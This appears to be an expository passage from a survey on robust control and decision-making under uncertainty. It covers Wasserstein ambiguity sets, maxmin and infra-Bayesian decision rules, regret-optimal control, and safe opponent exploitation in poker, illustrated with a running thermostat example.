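The *Wasserstein distance* avoids this by measuring how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Control theorists mostly use the version that takes the smallest possible root-mean-square distance moved. The ambiguity set is then a *Wasserstein ball*, which contains every distribution within distance ρ of the nominal one. If the nominal distribution is a standard Gaussian and ρ = 0.5, the opponent can shift the mean by 0.5, which raises the average square from 1 to 1.25, or stretch the distribution by a factor of 1.5, which raises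 it to 2.25.

In *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) proved that stretching is the best choice in a much more general problem. They studied the LQG problem with a noisy sensor and let the opponent choose the law of each noise term from a separate ball around a Gaussian, provided that noise terms at different times were uncorrelated. The worst law is Gaussian with mean zero and a larger covariance than the nominal one, even though the opponent may choose laws that are far from Gaussian. The best controller is still linear. A predictable bias doesn't help the opponent, because the controller can cancel it with a constant correction. The result also holds for relative entropy and several other measures of distance.

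An engineer who distrusts the noise statistics can therefore increase the assumed noise and solve an ordinary LQG problem. Engineers already did this by hand to restore stability margins. The theorem justifies the practice, but for a different problem. Here the opponent must choose noise terms that don't depend on the controller's action, whereas the actuator error in Doyle's example does depend on it.

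That restriction matters a great deal in the thermostat example. When the controller can see the state, the LQG gain is the same for all independent noise with mean zero, so it is already robust to every such distribution in the set. Taşkesen and colleagues note this for LQG control in general. The opponent penalized for relative entropy raises the gain to 0.5 or more only because it can make its pushes depend on the state.

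Two later results let the noise be correlated in time. In *Distributionally robust LMI synthesis for LTI systems*, Gramlich, Yan and colleagues (2025) considered plants that run forever and wrote each admissible disturbance as nominal noise plus a deviation with a limited mean square. This turns the problem into robust H₂ synthesis, in which the designer minimizes the average cost while part of the system is uncertain. Robust control theory could already handle such problems, and standard software can solve this one for both independent and correlated noise.

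Nylöf, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, studied runs of fixed length and put a single Wasserstein ball around the law of the whole noise sequence. The opponent can choose any law in the ball, including those under which the noise is correlated over time. Earlier proofs relied on a separation between estimation and control that fails when the noise is correlated. An *affine* controller, meaning a linear function of the measurements plus a constant, is still optimal against the worst law in the ball.

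They compared this controller with LQG control and with the controller of Taşkesen and colleagues on a simulated ring-shaped power network of 20 nodes. The controllers read noisy frequency measurements at every second node. The new controller's opponent had the same total budget as the older robust controller's, but could use it across time. When they added correlated noise above a strength of 0.15, on a scale where the nominal noise has variance 1, the new controller had the lowest cost. Below that strength it was mildly worse than the others. The runs lasted two time steps, so the experiment doesn't show how large the benefit is when correlations can build up over a long run.

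When the nominal law is a list of n measurements, the worst law in a Wasserstein ball around it has at most n + 1 separate values, as Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) point out in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*. Real wind varies continuously, so a controller designed for this worst law may be too cautious. With few measurements, the engineer may also need a very large ball to be confident that it contains the true law. Cescon and colleagues therefore add a penalty for departing from a reference law, such as a Gaussian fitted to the wind. Every law in the resulting set has a continuous spread if the reference law does, and the set always lies inside the corresponding Wasserstein ball. A stronger penalty shrinks the set further, so it may exclude the true law if the reference law is badly chosen.

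*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) shows that, for small balls, the extra cost of this protection grows at most in proportion to the ball's radius.

### Maxmin expected utility and infra-Bayesianism

*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) connects the history of risk-averse control with decision theory, which offers a separate justification for using several probability laws at once. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability law explains both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse.

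Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a few axioms about preferences lead to a rule that explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn experiment. Under this rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, the decision maker has a set of probability laws and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across them is highest. In the experiment, the decision maker picks red over black because red wins with probability 1/3 under every law, while black may never win. They pick "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" because the first wins with probability 2/3 under every law, while the second may win only 1/3 of the time. An engineer who designs a controller for an ambiguity set follows the same rule, with cost in place of utility. In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini extended the axioms to decision makers who penalize the opponent for departing from a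 nominal law, as in risk-sensitive control.

The rule can reverse a player's choice after new information. Suppose a player has bet on "black or yellow", a ball is drawn, and a referee reveals only that it isn't yellow. The player may now switch to red. If the player updates each law separately, the chance of red is at least 1/3 and the chance of black may be zero, so the rule recommends switching. But a player who expects to switch has in effect bet on "red or yellow", which the rule ranked lower at the start. Ordinary Bayesian updating, with a single law, never produces such a reversal.

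Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory called *infra-Bayesianism* that removes this problem. It gives each law in the set an extra number, the utility that the plan would have earned under that law in the cases that didn't happen. In the urn, this number is y, the chance of yellow under that law. Staying with black is then worth y + (2/3 − y), or 2/3, under every law. Switching to red is worth y + 1/3, which may be as low as 1/3, so the player stays with black, as planned.

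Kosoy was motivated by a problem with Bayesian learning agents. Their guarantees usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, which is implausible when the world is far more complicated than the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For a thermostat, one such hypothesis is that draughts never exceed a certain strength, whenever they come. The agent then plans for the worst probability distribution that fits the hypothesis. If the hypothesis specifies the draughts completely, only one distribution fits, and the agent minimizes the average cost. If it only limits their size, the agent faces the bounded opponent of the worst-case model. A learning agent can hold many such hypotheses and give more weight to those that fit what it observes. Its guarantee then requires only that one of them is true of the part of the world it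 describes.

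## Regret and the price of preparing for the worst

In every design so far, the engineer must choose a disturbance model, a size limit or an ambiguity set before the plant runs. Critics of the worst-case model object that it wastes effort when the worst case doesn't happen. For the thermostat, the formulas for average cost and worst-case gain show how much effort is wasted.

| Controller | Average cost under unit white noise | Worst-case gain |
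|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| LQG, u = −0.414x | 0.414 | 0.765 |
| H-infinity, u = −x | 0.500 | 0.707 |

If the draughts are white noise, the H-infinity controller has the same average total penalty as no controller at all. It halves the average squared error, from 0.5 to 0.25, but its heating and cooling adds a penalty of 0.25. Its worst-case gain, however, is 7.6 per cent lower than that of the LQG controller.

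Operations researchers call such a loss the *price of robustness*. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) credits the idea to Bertsimas and Sim and defines it as the performance a robust solution gives up in the nominal scenario, the one the designer treats as standard. Here the nominal scenario is white noise, and the loss is 0.086, or 21 per cent of the LQG cost.

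Most of that increase in average cost comes from insisting on the smallest possible γ. The design for γ = 1, u = −0.5x, has an average cost of 0.417 and a worst-case gain of 0.745. It achieves a third of the improvement in the guarantee with 3 per cent of the increase in average cost. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) proves that, when the controller sees the whole state, the increase is at most proportional to 1/γ⁴. The increase stays small for plants that are about equally easy to control in every direction, but it can be large if disturbances excite one mode of the closed loop much more easily than the others.

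The thermostat has only one state, and other plants give very different figures. In *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021) computed both criteria for standard models of an aircraft, a helicopter and a chemical reactor. The table compares the two designs on each plant.

| Plant | Average cost of H-infinity, as a multiple of LQG's | Squared worst-case gain of LQG, as a multiple of H-infinity's |
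|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Aircraft | 88 | 1.2 |
| Helicopter | 120 | 2.4 |
| Reactor | 17 | 3.3 |

For the aircraft, preparing for the worst is a poor tradeoff because it cuts the squared gain by only a fifth and raises the average cost 88-fold. The H-infinity criterion depends only on the most damaging frequency, so lowering the cost at other frequencies does not improve it. In the helicopter model, the H-infinity controller's average cost over all frequencies is as high as its peak cost.

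The reactor shows the opposite weakness. Its LQG controller does well on average, but a disturbance concentrated at the controller's worst frequency raises the LQG objective 56 times as much as white noise of the same energy. Noisy sensors can have a similar effect. In one test case in *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (2023), the LQG controller's peak is more than ten times its average. Doyle's counterexample is more extreme, with an actuator that is only 6 per cent too strong making the system unstable under LQG control.

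Some engineers keep the worst-case approach but give its rarest cases less weight. Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust H∞ control under stochastic requirements*, consider systems with uncertain parameters, where a few very unlikely combinations often determine the whole design. Instead of optimizing for the single worst combination, they minimize the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average result over the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent. On a mechanical system, this greatly improved overall performance but made it worse in some very rare cases.

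### Competing with the best fixed controller

Another approach is to judge a controller by its *regret*, the extra cost it incurs compared with a reference controller that faces the same disturbances. This avoids choosing a disturbance model in advance. In *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019) call H-infinity control "overly pessimistic" and propose an algorithm that adjusts its controller as the disturbances arrive.

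The plant runs in steps, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, with A and B known. The disturbances can be anything up to a size W. The algorithm chooses its action by the rule

u_t = −Kx_t + M₁w_{t−1} + M₂w_{t−2} + … + M_H w_{t−H}

Here K is a fixed gain that keeps the plant stable, and the M's are weights that the algorithm changes as it runs. The algorithm can use past disturbances because it can calculate each one from the state that followed, as w_{t−1} = x_t − Ax_{t−1} − Bu_{t−1}. After each step, it calculates what the latest cost would have been if it had used the current weights over the recent past, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that cost.

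Basing the action on past disturbances makes this search reliable. If the weights stay fixed over time, the states and actions are linear functions of them, so the cost is convex in the weights and any local minimum is a global one. The cost is not generally convex in the gain K. Because K keeps the plant stable, the effects of old disturbances fade, so H needs to grow only logarithmically with the length of the run.

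The benchmark is the fixed rule u = −Kx that performs best in hindsight, among rules that stabilize the plant at some guaranteed rate. Agarwal and colleagues prove that over T steps the regret is at most a constant times GW²√T log T, where G limits how steep the cost function is. The bound on regret per step therefore shrinks as the run gets longer, falling almost sevenfold from 10,000 steps to a million.

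If the thermostat's time is divided into short steps, the algorithm's average cost would approach 0.414 or less under white noise and 0.5 or less with the window open, without the algorithm being told which case applied. The guarantee still covers the worst disturbance sequence, but the reference controller is evaluated on the same sequence.

Foster and Simchowitz (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control*, later tightened the regret bound to roughly the cube of log T when the plant is known and the cost is a known quadratic function. The controllers they compare against include both the LQG and the H-infinity gains, so over a long run the algorithm does nearly as well as the better of the two. They also cite proofs that logarithmic regret is impossible if the plant is unknown, even when the noise is Gaussian.

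The reference controllers don't have to be linear. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) allows any list of N controllers for a known linear plant. At each step, the algorithm calculates where each controller would have brought the plant under the disturbances so far. It averages these paths, giving more weight to the lower-cost ones, and steers the real plant along the average. Its regret comes from choosing the wrong path to follow and from steering the plant onto a new path when the average shifts. If the paths stay within a limited distance of each other and the cost of moving between them is bounded, the regret is at most proportional to √(T log N). Going from 10 controllers to 1,000 raises this bound by 73 per cent. For costs that curve upward at some minimum rate, as squared costs do, the bound is proportional to log N and doesn't grow with time.

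A weakness of this kind of regret is that the best fixed controller may itself perform poorly. In *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control*, Goel and Hassibi (2020) describe disturbances that alternate between random and adversarial periods. An average-case controller suits the random periods and a worst-case controller the adversarial ones, so an algorithm that converges to any single controller has a higher cost than necessary. The penalty is small for a thermostat that alternates between long stretches of white noise and long stretches with the window open, spending half its time in each. The best single gain has an average cost of 0.477, compared with 0.457 for switching between the best gains for the two conditions.

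Regret is harder to interpret when disturbances respond to the controller. Foster and Simchowitz let the opponent choose each disturbance after seeing the algorithm's earlier actions, but they calculate regret by running the reference controller against the same disturbances that the algorithm met. If the opponent is a neighbour who watches the thermostat and decides when to open the window, the neighbour would have opened it at different times had the reference controller been running. Low regret against such a neighbour therefore doesn't mean that the reference controller would have done no better in the same house.

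### Competing with a controller that knows the future

Goel, Hassibi and their co-authors compare the controller with a much stronger rival, a *clairvoyant* controller that receives the whole disturbance sequence in advance and chooses the cheapest actions for it. *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (2020) sets the goal of making the largest value, over all disturbances, of

(cost − clairvoyant cost) / disturbance energy

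as small as possible. The H-infinity criterion is the same except that it doesn't subtract the clairvoyant cost. Sabag and colleagues argue that subtracting it gives the design a baseline. If even a clairvoyant controller would pay a lot for some disturbance, a high cost there is excusable, but if foresight would make the cost low, the controller should keep it low too.

For the thermostat, the clairvoyant controller's cost per unit of disturbance energy at frequency ω is 1/(ω² + 2). Against a constant push (ω = 0), this is 0.5, the same as for the H-infinity controller, because foresight doesn't help against a push that never changes. Under unit white noise, its average cost is 0.354. Another design's worst-case regret is the largest amount, over all frequencies, by which its cost exceeds the clairvoyant controller's.

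| Controller | Worst-case regret | Disturbance that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Constant push |
| LQG, u = −0.414x | 0.086 | Constant push |
| H-infinity, u = −x | 0.086 | Oscillation with a period of 3.7 |
| Best fixed gain, u = −0.58x | 0.049 | Oscillation with a period of about 6 |
| Regret-optimal, u = −0.414x − 0.146w | 0.021 | All frequencies equally |

The LQG and H-infinity controllers have exactly the same worst-case regret, but different disturbances cause it. Sabag and colleagues prove that the regret-optimal controller for any linear plant is the LQG controller plus a correction that depends on the disturbances so far. In the thermostat example, the controller can calculate the current push from how fast the room's temperature is changing, and the correction cancels about 15 per cent of that push. This cuts the worst-case regret to a quarter of the LQG controller's.

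The correction also makes the average cost infinite under ideal white noise, because the term −0.146w passes the noise straight to the heater. The regret-optimal controller's excess cost over the clairvoyant one is the same at every frequency, and white noise contains all frequencies. Smoothing the correction makes the average cost finite but increases the worst-case regret.

Sabag and colleagues tested the controller on three discrete-time models, and its average cost is finite in all of them. That cost is 17 per cent above the LQG cost for the aircraft, but 13 times the LQG cost for the reactor and 66 times for the helicopter. Their abstract describes the controller as generally close to the best on both average cost and worst-case gain. Their figures support this only for the worst-case gain, whose square is within 23 per cent of the best value for all three models.

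Regret-optimal control is still a worst-case design. Goel and Hassibi (2021) show in *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control* how to build a second plant, with twice as many states, whose H-infinity controller is the regret-optimal controller of the original. The guarantee differs from that of the learning algorithms, whose average regret per step against the best fixed controller shrinks towards zero. Under a constant push of 1, the regret-optimal thermostat's regret against the clairvoyant one grows by 0.021 per unit of time for as long as the push lasts.

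When the state and the disturbance can be seen exactly, one clairvoyant controller is best against every disturbance, so it is the obvious reference. Goel and Hassibi proved in 2020 that this fails when the measurements are noisy. What a controller measures then depends on its own earlier actions, and no single offline controller has the lowest cost in every case. They used the offline controller with the lowest average cost as the reference, and noted that the one with the lowest worst-case gain was another option. An engineer with a noisy sensor therefore still has to choose between the random and worst-case models when picking a reference.

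Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of uncertainty. *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) allows the plant model to be wrong and measures regret against a clairvoyant controller on a plant that matches the model exactly. *Infinite-Horizon Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control* (2024) places a Wasserstein ball around the probability distribution of the whole disturbance sequence. Earlier designs of this type handled only runs of fixed length and needed more computation for longer runs.

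### How much H-infinity control regrets

Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, used the clairvoyant controller to measure how much H-infinity control loses by being cautious. They define the *disturbance-reality gap*, Δw, as the difference between the actual disturbance sequence and the worst-case one that the controller prepares for. The regret is at most

k₁‖Δw‖ + k₂‖Δw‖²

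where ‖Δw‖² is the energy of the gap, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the plant. If the worst case happens exactly as predicted, the regret is zero. The controller and the worst-case disturbance form a saddle point, so even a clairvoyant controller can't do better against that disturbance. The thermostat behaves the same way. The H-infinity controller has no regret with the window open, but under white noise it pays 0.146 per unit of time more than the clairvoyant controller. The LQG controller pays 0.061 more.

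Karapetyan and colleagues then considered an optimistic controller that forecasts the disturbance and acts as if the forecast were correct. Its regret is at most a constant times the energy of the forecast error, with no term proportional to the error's size. For a forecast error as large as the disturbance-reality gap, this bound is always lower than the H-infinity bound, partly because the H-infinity controller's feedback gain would be wrong even without disturbances. But both bounds are upper limits, so the higher one doesn't prove that H-infinity control has more regret in any given case. In simulations of a one-state plant over 100 steps with random disturbances, both controllers' regret grew at about the rate the bounds predict.

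### Simulations of the three designs

Sabag and colleagues also simulated the LQG, H-infinity and regret-optimal controllers on a model of a Boeing 747 at 40,000 feet, averaging the costs over 30 trials.

- Under white noise, LQG had the lowest cost and the regret-optimal controller came close to it.
- With a small constant push added, the regret-optimal controller was best.
- With the power of the push doubled, the H-infinity controller won, the regret-optimal controller was close behind and LQG did poorly.

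The results were similar for noise that drifts, where each value is a fraction of the previous one plus a random term. LQG performed best when the fraction was 0.1, the regret-optimal controller when it was 0.9, and the H-infinity controller when it was 0.99. The constant-push tests put LQG at a disadvantage because the researchers pushed in the direction where it is weakest.

*On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (Martin, Furieri and colleagues, 2023) tests more types of disturbance. Its controllers plan 20 steps ahead, carry out the first few actions and plan again, while keeping the state and the actions within safe limits. The LQG and H-infinity controllers plan again at every step. The plant has three states, and each run lasts 60 steps. The table gives the average cost per unit of disturbance energy over ten runs.

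| Disturbance | LQG | H-infinity | Regret, new plan every step | Regret, new plan every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 8.42 | 9.02 | 8.42 | 12.39 |
| Constant push | 18.56 | 16.56 | 18.56 | 7.99 |
| Ramp | 12.54 | 11.14 | 12.54 | 5.96 |
| Sine wave | 14.38 | 13.38 | 14.39 | 7.20 |
| Sawtooth | 12.15 | 11.62 | 12.15 | 7.52 |
| Staircase | 15.63 | 14.05 | 15.63 | 7.14 |

When it replans every ten steps, the regret-based controller has about half the control cost of the other two under most of the regular disturbances, but its cost is 47 per cent higher than LQG's under Gaussian noise. Replanning more often removes the advantage, because each new plan starts only from the current state, without the record of past disturbances. The correction then disappears, leaving only the LQG controller.

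The regret-based controller has an advantage because it uses memory of the steady push, while the LQG and H-infinity controllers in this test have no memory. An engineer who expected slowly changing pushes would have added a term that accumulates past errors, but the test doesn't include such a controller. It therefore shows how much regret-based control helps when the engineer has chosen the wrong disturbance model, but not how it compares with a controller designed for a well-chosen model.

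### The price of a small ambiguity set

Protecting against a wrong noise distribution doesn't worsen performance when it leaves the controller unchanged, as in LQG control with a fully observed state. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (2026) finds that a single gain stays optimal even for ambiguity sets in which the worst-case covariance depends on the gain. The choice of set then changes only the control cost that the engineer can guarantee.

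With a noisy sensor the controller usually does change, and Martin and Belgioioso worked out how much this can cost. They compare two controllers under the true law of the noise. One is the best controller for that law, and the other minimizes the worst-case average cost over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around recorded data. If the ball contains the true law, the robust controller's cost exceeds the best possible cost by at most a fraction

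2ρ(2β + ρ)/λ

Here β is the largest standard deviation of the recorded noise in any direction, and λ is the smallest true variance. For large ρ, the bound grows as ρ² instead of in proportion to ρ. If β and λ are both 1, the excess is at most 4 per cent for ρ = 0.01, 42 per cent for ρ = 0.1 and 600 per cent for ρ = 1.

A small ball is safe only with enough data to be confident that it contains the true distribution. To keep the excess below a fraction ε with high probability, the number of recorded runs must grow as 1/ε^d for small ε, where d is the number of random values in one run. The paper gives d = 14 for its five-step test, so halving ε multiplies the required number of runs by 2¹⁴, about 16,000. The theorem also assumes that very large disturbances are even rarer than under a Gaussian distribution.

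The simulations suggest that far fewer data are enough in practice. Martin and Belgioioso used an unstable plant with two states and Gaussian noise, and 50 to 50,000 recorded runs. The bound on the excess cost often held even when the ball was too small to contain the true law. With only 50 or 100 runs, the true cost at first fell as the radius increased from near zero. A controller fitted closely to so few runs captures their chance variation as well as the real pattern, and a little robustness corrects for this. With more data, the cost rose steadily with the radius.

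## When another optimizer is a worst-case disturbance

Recorded disturbances are a guide to future ones only if whatever produces them keeps behaving in the same way. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made this point in the 1950s in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He described the scientist as playing a game against disorder, and asked which of two devils was the opponent. The Augustinian devil is only the absence of order, which may be hard to work out but doesn't change its behaviour once someone has. The Manichaean devil is determined to win, so it bluffs and changes its policy as soon as anyone starts to see through it. Wiener put nature in the Augustinian class and cited Einstein's remark that "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean." He added that physicists can succeed despite bad days, but a chess player's worst moments decide the game.

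The random model treats everything outside the controller as disorder with no goals (Norbert Wiener's Augustinian devil), and the worst-case model treats it as an opponent trying to defeat the controller (his Manichaean devil). A competitor, a neighbour or another AI system may fit neither model, because it has goals, unlike the weather, but those goals may have little to do with the controller.

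### Four conditions

The worst-case model gives a valid bound for any agent that stays within the assumed budget. It predicts what the agent will actually do only under four conditions:

- The agent's aims are exactly opposed to the controller's.
- The agent sees the plant's state or knows the controller's rule.
- The agent can find the most damaging move.
- The designer knows how much the agent can spend.

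Under white noise, the γ = 1 thermostat, u = −0.5x, has an average cost of 0.417 if nobody interferes. Its worst-case opponent, who is penalized 1 per unit of energy, raises that to 0.625. A neighbour with the same energy penalty who wants the room off target, but doesn't care about the heating bill, pushes less hard, and the cost is 0.56. A neighbour with a heater who wants the same temperature as the thermostat brings the cost down to 0.35. The worst-case model therefore exaggerates the harm when aims are only partly opposed, and it predicts a push in the wrong direction when they coincide.

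The worst-case opponent raises the cost to 0.625 by always pushing the room's temperature further in the direction the noise has already moved it. An opponent that can't observe the temperature can't do that. Under the same energy penalty, its best schedule is never to push, so the cost stays at 0.417.

*Finding the worst move.* A room controlled by the thermostat u = −x receives 100 kicks of 0.1 degrees per unit of time. It stays about 0.5 degrees from its target if the kicks have random directions, but 5 degrees away if they all go the same way. An opponent who simulates 1,000 random sequences of kicks and uses the most damaging one moves the room about 1.7 degrees. With a million sequences, the opponent moves it about 2.4 degrees. An opponent who understands that kicks in the same direction add up can move it the full 5 degrees without simulating any sequences. The damage therefore depends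 on the opponent's search method as well as on how long the opponent searches.

The worst-case model assumes that the disturbance budget is known. For the thermostat, getting the budget wrong only rescales the bound, because the guarantee limits the cost per unit of disturbance energy. For a plant with a limited restoring force, such as x' = −arctan(x) + w, a push slightly stronger than expected can remove the guarantee. The form of the budget can also be wrong. With a noisy sensor, the standard H-infinity game gives the opponent a single energy budget for disturbing both the plant and the sensor, so a large disturbance to one rules out a large disturbance to the other. Bernhardsson and Hagander (1993), in *Stochastic differential games approach to mixed H2/H-control*, call this coupling unnatural and prefer to treat some of the signals as random.

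In games such as poker, the rules specify every move an opponent can make. This settles the budget question, so these games are convenient for studying the other three conditions.

### Matching pennies

Two players, Ann and Bob, each show a coin. Ann wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. She believes that Bob shows heads 60 per cent of the time. If Ann shows heads with probability h and Bob with probability q, her average winnings per round are

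(2h − 1)(2q − 1)

| Ann shows heads | Average winnings if Bob shows heads 60% of the time | Average winnings if Bob knows h and plays against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2 | −1 |
| 75% of the time | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |

For each extra 0.1 Ann hopes to win, she risks losing another 0.5. Suppose she thinks her belief about Bob is right with probability p, and that otherwise she faces an adversary who knows h. Always showing heads then earns 0.2p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 5/6. She should always show heads in that case, and toss a fair coin if p is below 5/6. No value of p makes showing heads 75 per cent of the time the only best choice, but she would choose it if she had decided in advance to risk an average loss of at most 0.5.

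One argument for treating Bob as noise is that most agents aren't aiming at anyone in particular. Drivers cause traffic jams because they want to get home, and their combined effect on one commuter can be as regular as the weather. Even an opponent who wants to win may have fixed habits, in which case a probability distribution describes his behavior completely. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) models the opponent this way and gives an exact algorithm for updating a standard kind of prior over his strategy (a Dirichlet distribution). The player then needs only the average of the updated distribution, and finding the best reply to that average is a single-agent optimization. It takes time proportional to the size of the game, however many opponents there are and whether or not their aims conflict with the player's.

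If Ann starts out thinking every value of q equally likely, and Bob shows heads in 60 of 100 rounds, her estimate of q is 61/102, or 0.598, and her best reply is to show heads every time. After a single round in which Bob shows heads, her estimate is already 2/3 and her best reply is the same. The method relies heavily on Bob's habits being fixed.

An opponent who adapts can use this against her. Suppose Ann is more careful and tosses a fair coin until the evidence that Bob shows heads 60 per cent of the time, rather than half the time, reaches odds of 100 to 1. This typically takes about 230 rounds. Bob can supply this evidence without losing anything on average, because every strategy breaks even against a fair coin. After 138 heads and 92 tails, Ann switches to heads and Bob switches to tails. If she plays heads until the counts are level, she loses 46 rounds in a row. Against a player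 who really did show heads 60 per cent of the time, she would need 230 rounds on average to win that back.

If the game is long, Ann can do better by continuing to randomize while gradually shifting her probabilities towards whichever side would have won more so far. The standard version of this algorithm limits her average loss over 10,000 rounds to about 0.012 per round against any opponent, including one who adapts. It still earns about 0.19 per round against an opponent who always plays one side with 60 per cent probability. The argument for the worst-case answer is therefore strongest when the game is short or when one loss is too large to recover from.

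### Counter-strategies in poker

In matching pennies, Ann's winnings rise at a constant rate as she gives up safety. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) found that the trade-off is much better in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

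They first computed a counter-strategy to each of seven existing poker programs. They typically watched a program play 5 million hands, counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and worked out the strategy that wins the most against those frequencies. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they did the calculation in a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical and has 6 billion states.

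They then computed a *restricted Nash response* to each program. This is the equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p on each hand and may otherwise play in any way. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is the best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss wins more against the model. The opponent's free play already inflicts the largest possible loss on the response, so a strategy that won more against the model without a larger worst-case loss would also do better against the mixture of the model and the free play. No such strategy exists, because the response is already the best reply to that mixture.

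For each program, they chose p so that the worst-case loss, relative to equilibrium play, was close to 100. The table gives each counter-strategy's winnings against its target program. The last two columns average its results against the other six programs and an approximate equilibrium strategy.

| Target program | Equilibrium strategy against target | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Best response against the others | Restricted response against the others |
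|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −167 | 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −63 | 32 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −472 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −318 | 11 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | −11 | 52 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −30 | 50 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | −2 | 57 |

A best response can do badly against an opponent it was not built for. A60 is a weak program that loses 2,170 per hand to the best response to it, yet it beats the best responses to the other six programs. Even a small error in the model of the opponent can reduce winnings considerably. S1239 and S1399 differ only in how long their designers ran the same calculation, but the best response to S1399 wins 75 from S1239, while the best response to S1239 wins 106. The restricted response to S1399 wins 105 from S1239, only 6 less than the restricted response to S1239.

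The equilibrium strategy still does better against the same groups of other players, averaging between 46 and 62, which is more than the restricted response in every row. In the A60 row, the equilibrium strategy averages 51 and the restricted response averages 7, so the restricted response is better only for someone who expects to meet A60 in more than about one match in twelve.

Johanson and colleagues varied p and found that giving up a small part of the winnings removed most of the risk. Poker has thousands of different situations, and in some of them a departure from equilibrium wins a lot from a particular opponent at little risk. A low p selects mainly those departures. This kind of selection isn't possible in matching pennies, which has only one situation.

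In a last experiment, an algorithm chose among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands, based on how well each was doing. Against two competition programs not used in the design, the algorithm did better than the equilibrium strategy when it chose among restricted responses, but did poorly when it chose among best responses. The seven target programs played fixed strategies, so the experiments measure how much a player loses by misjudging an opponent that isn't trying to mislead it. Only the worst-case limit protects a player against an opponent that deliberately misleads it.

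### Exploiting an opponent within a limit

A player can exploit some of an opponent's mistakes without risking a loss. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a game that ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Against a fallible opponent, the player can follow any perfect line, choose a perfect line that this opponent handles badly, or make a move that would lose to a perfect opponent but confuses this one. Only the third option depends on the model of the opponent being right, because the first two guarantee at least a draw.

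Repeated games offer another way to exploit an opponent without risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) recounts a conjecture that a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent must always put the value of the game at risk. Tuomas Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried refuted it with algorithms that rely on *gifts*, moves that lose value even against an equilibrium strategy. Bob cannot make a gift in ordinary matching pennies, because all his strategies break even against a fair coin. Suppose the rules also let him drop his coin, which pays Ann 1. If he drops it once, she is 1 ahead of what the game guarantees her. She can then show heads for certain in the next round, because losing would only bring her back to zero.

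Researchers have since defined safety in several other ways. Ge et al. (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, require that trying to exploit an opponent not make a strategy more exploitable, even if the model of the opponent is inaccurate. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* uses an ambiguity set, a set of strategies that contains the opponent's real one with high probability. Its algorithm guarantees, also with high probability, an average payoff above the equilibrium value, but the guarantee depends on the set containing the opponent's real strategy.

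Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, designed a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model. Their program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions. It treats an action's frequency as a weakness only when a confidence interval around it lies at least 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The chance of any false alarm in the whole match is at most 5 per cent. The program then computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before using one, it searches the entire game for the opponent strategy that would cause the largest loss, and discards the response if that loss exceeds a preset limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss above the limit, even against an opponent who adapts and knows the strategy.

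Li and Huang tested the program on Leduc hold'em, a form of poker small enough for exact calculation. Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a restricted response with p = 0.5 gained 46 per cent as much as the best response and was 6 per cent as exploitable. Over 24 opponents, the program won 6.2 times as much as a rule that plays the equilibrium strategy until it has strong evidence and then exploits fully. Li and Huang also tried a simple mixture that follows the best response on some hands and the equilibrium on others. Its worst-case loss was 13.6 times the budget, because it has the same weaknesses as the best response. In a larger version of the game, the program often failed to confirm any weakness in a short match, so it stayed safe but gained little.

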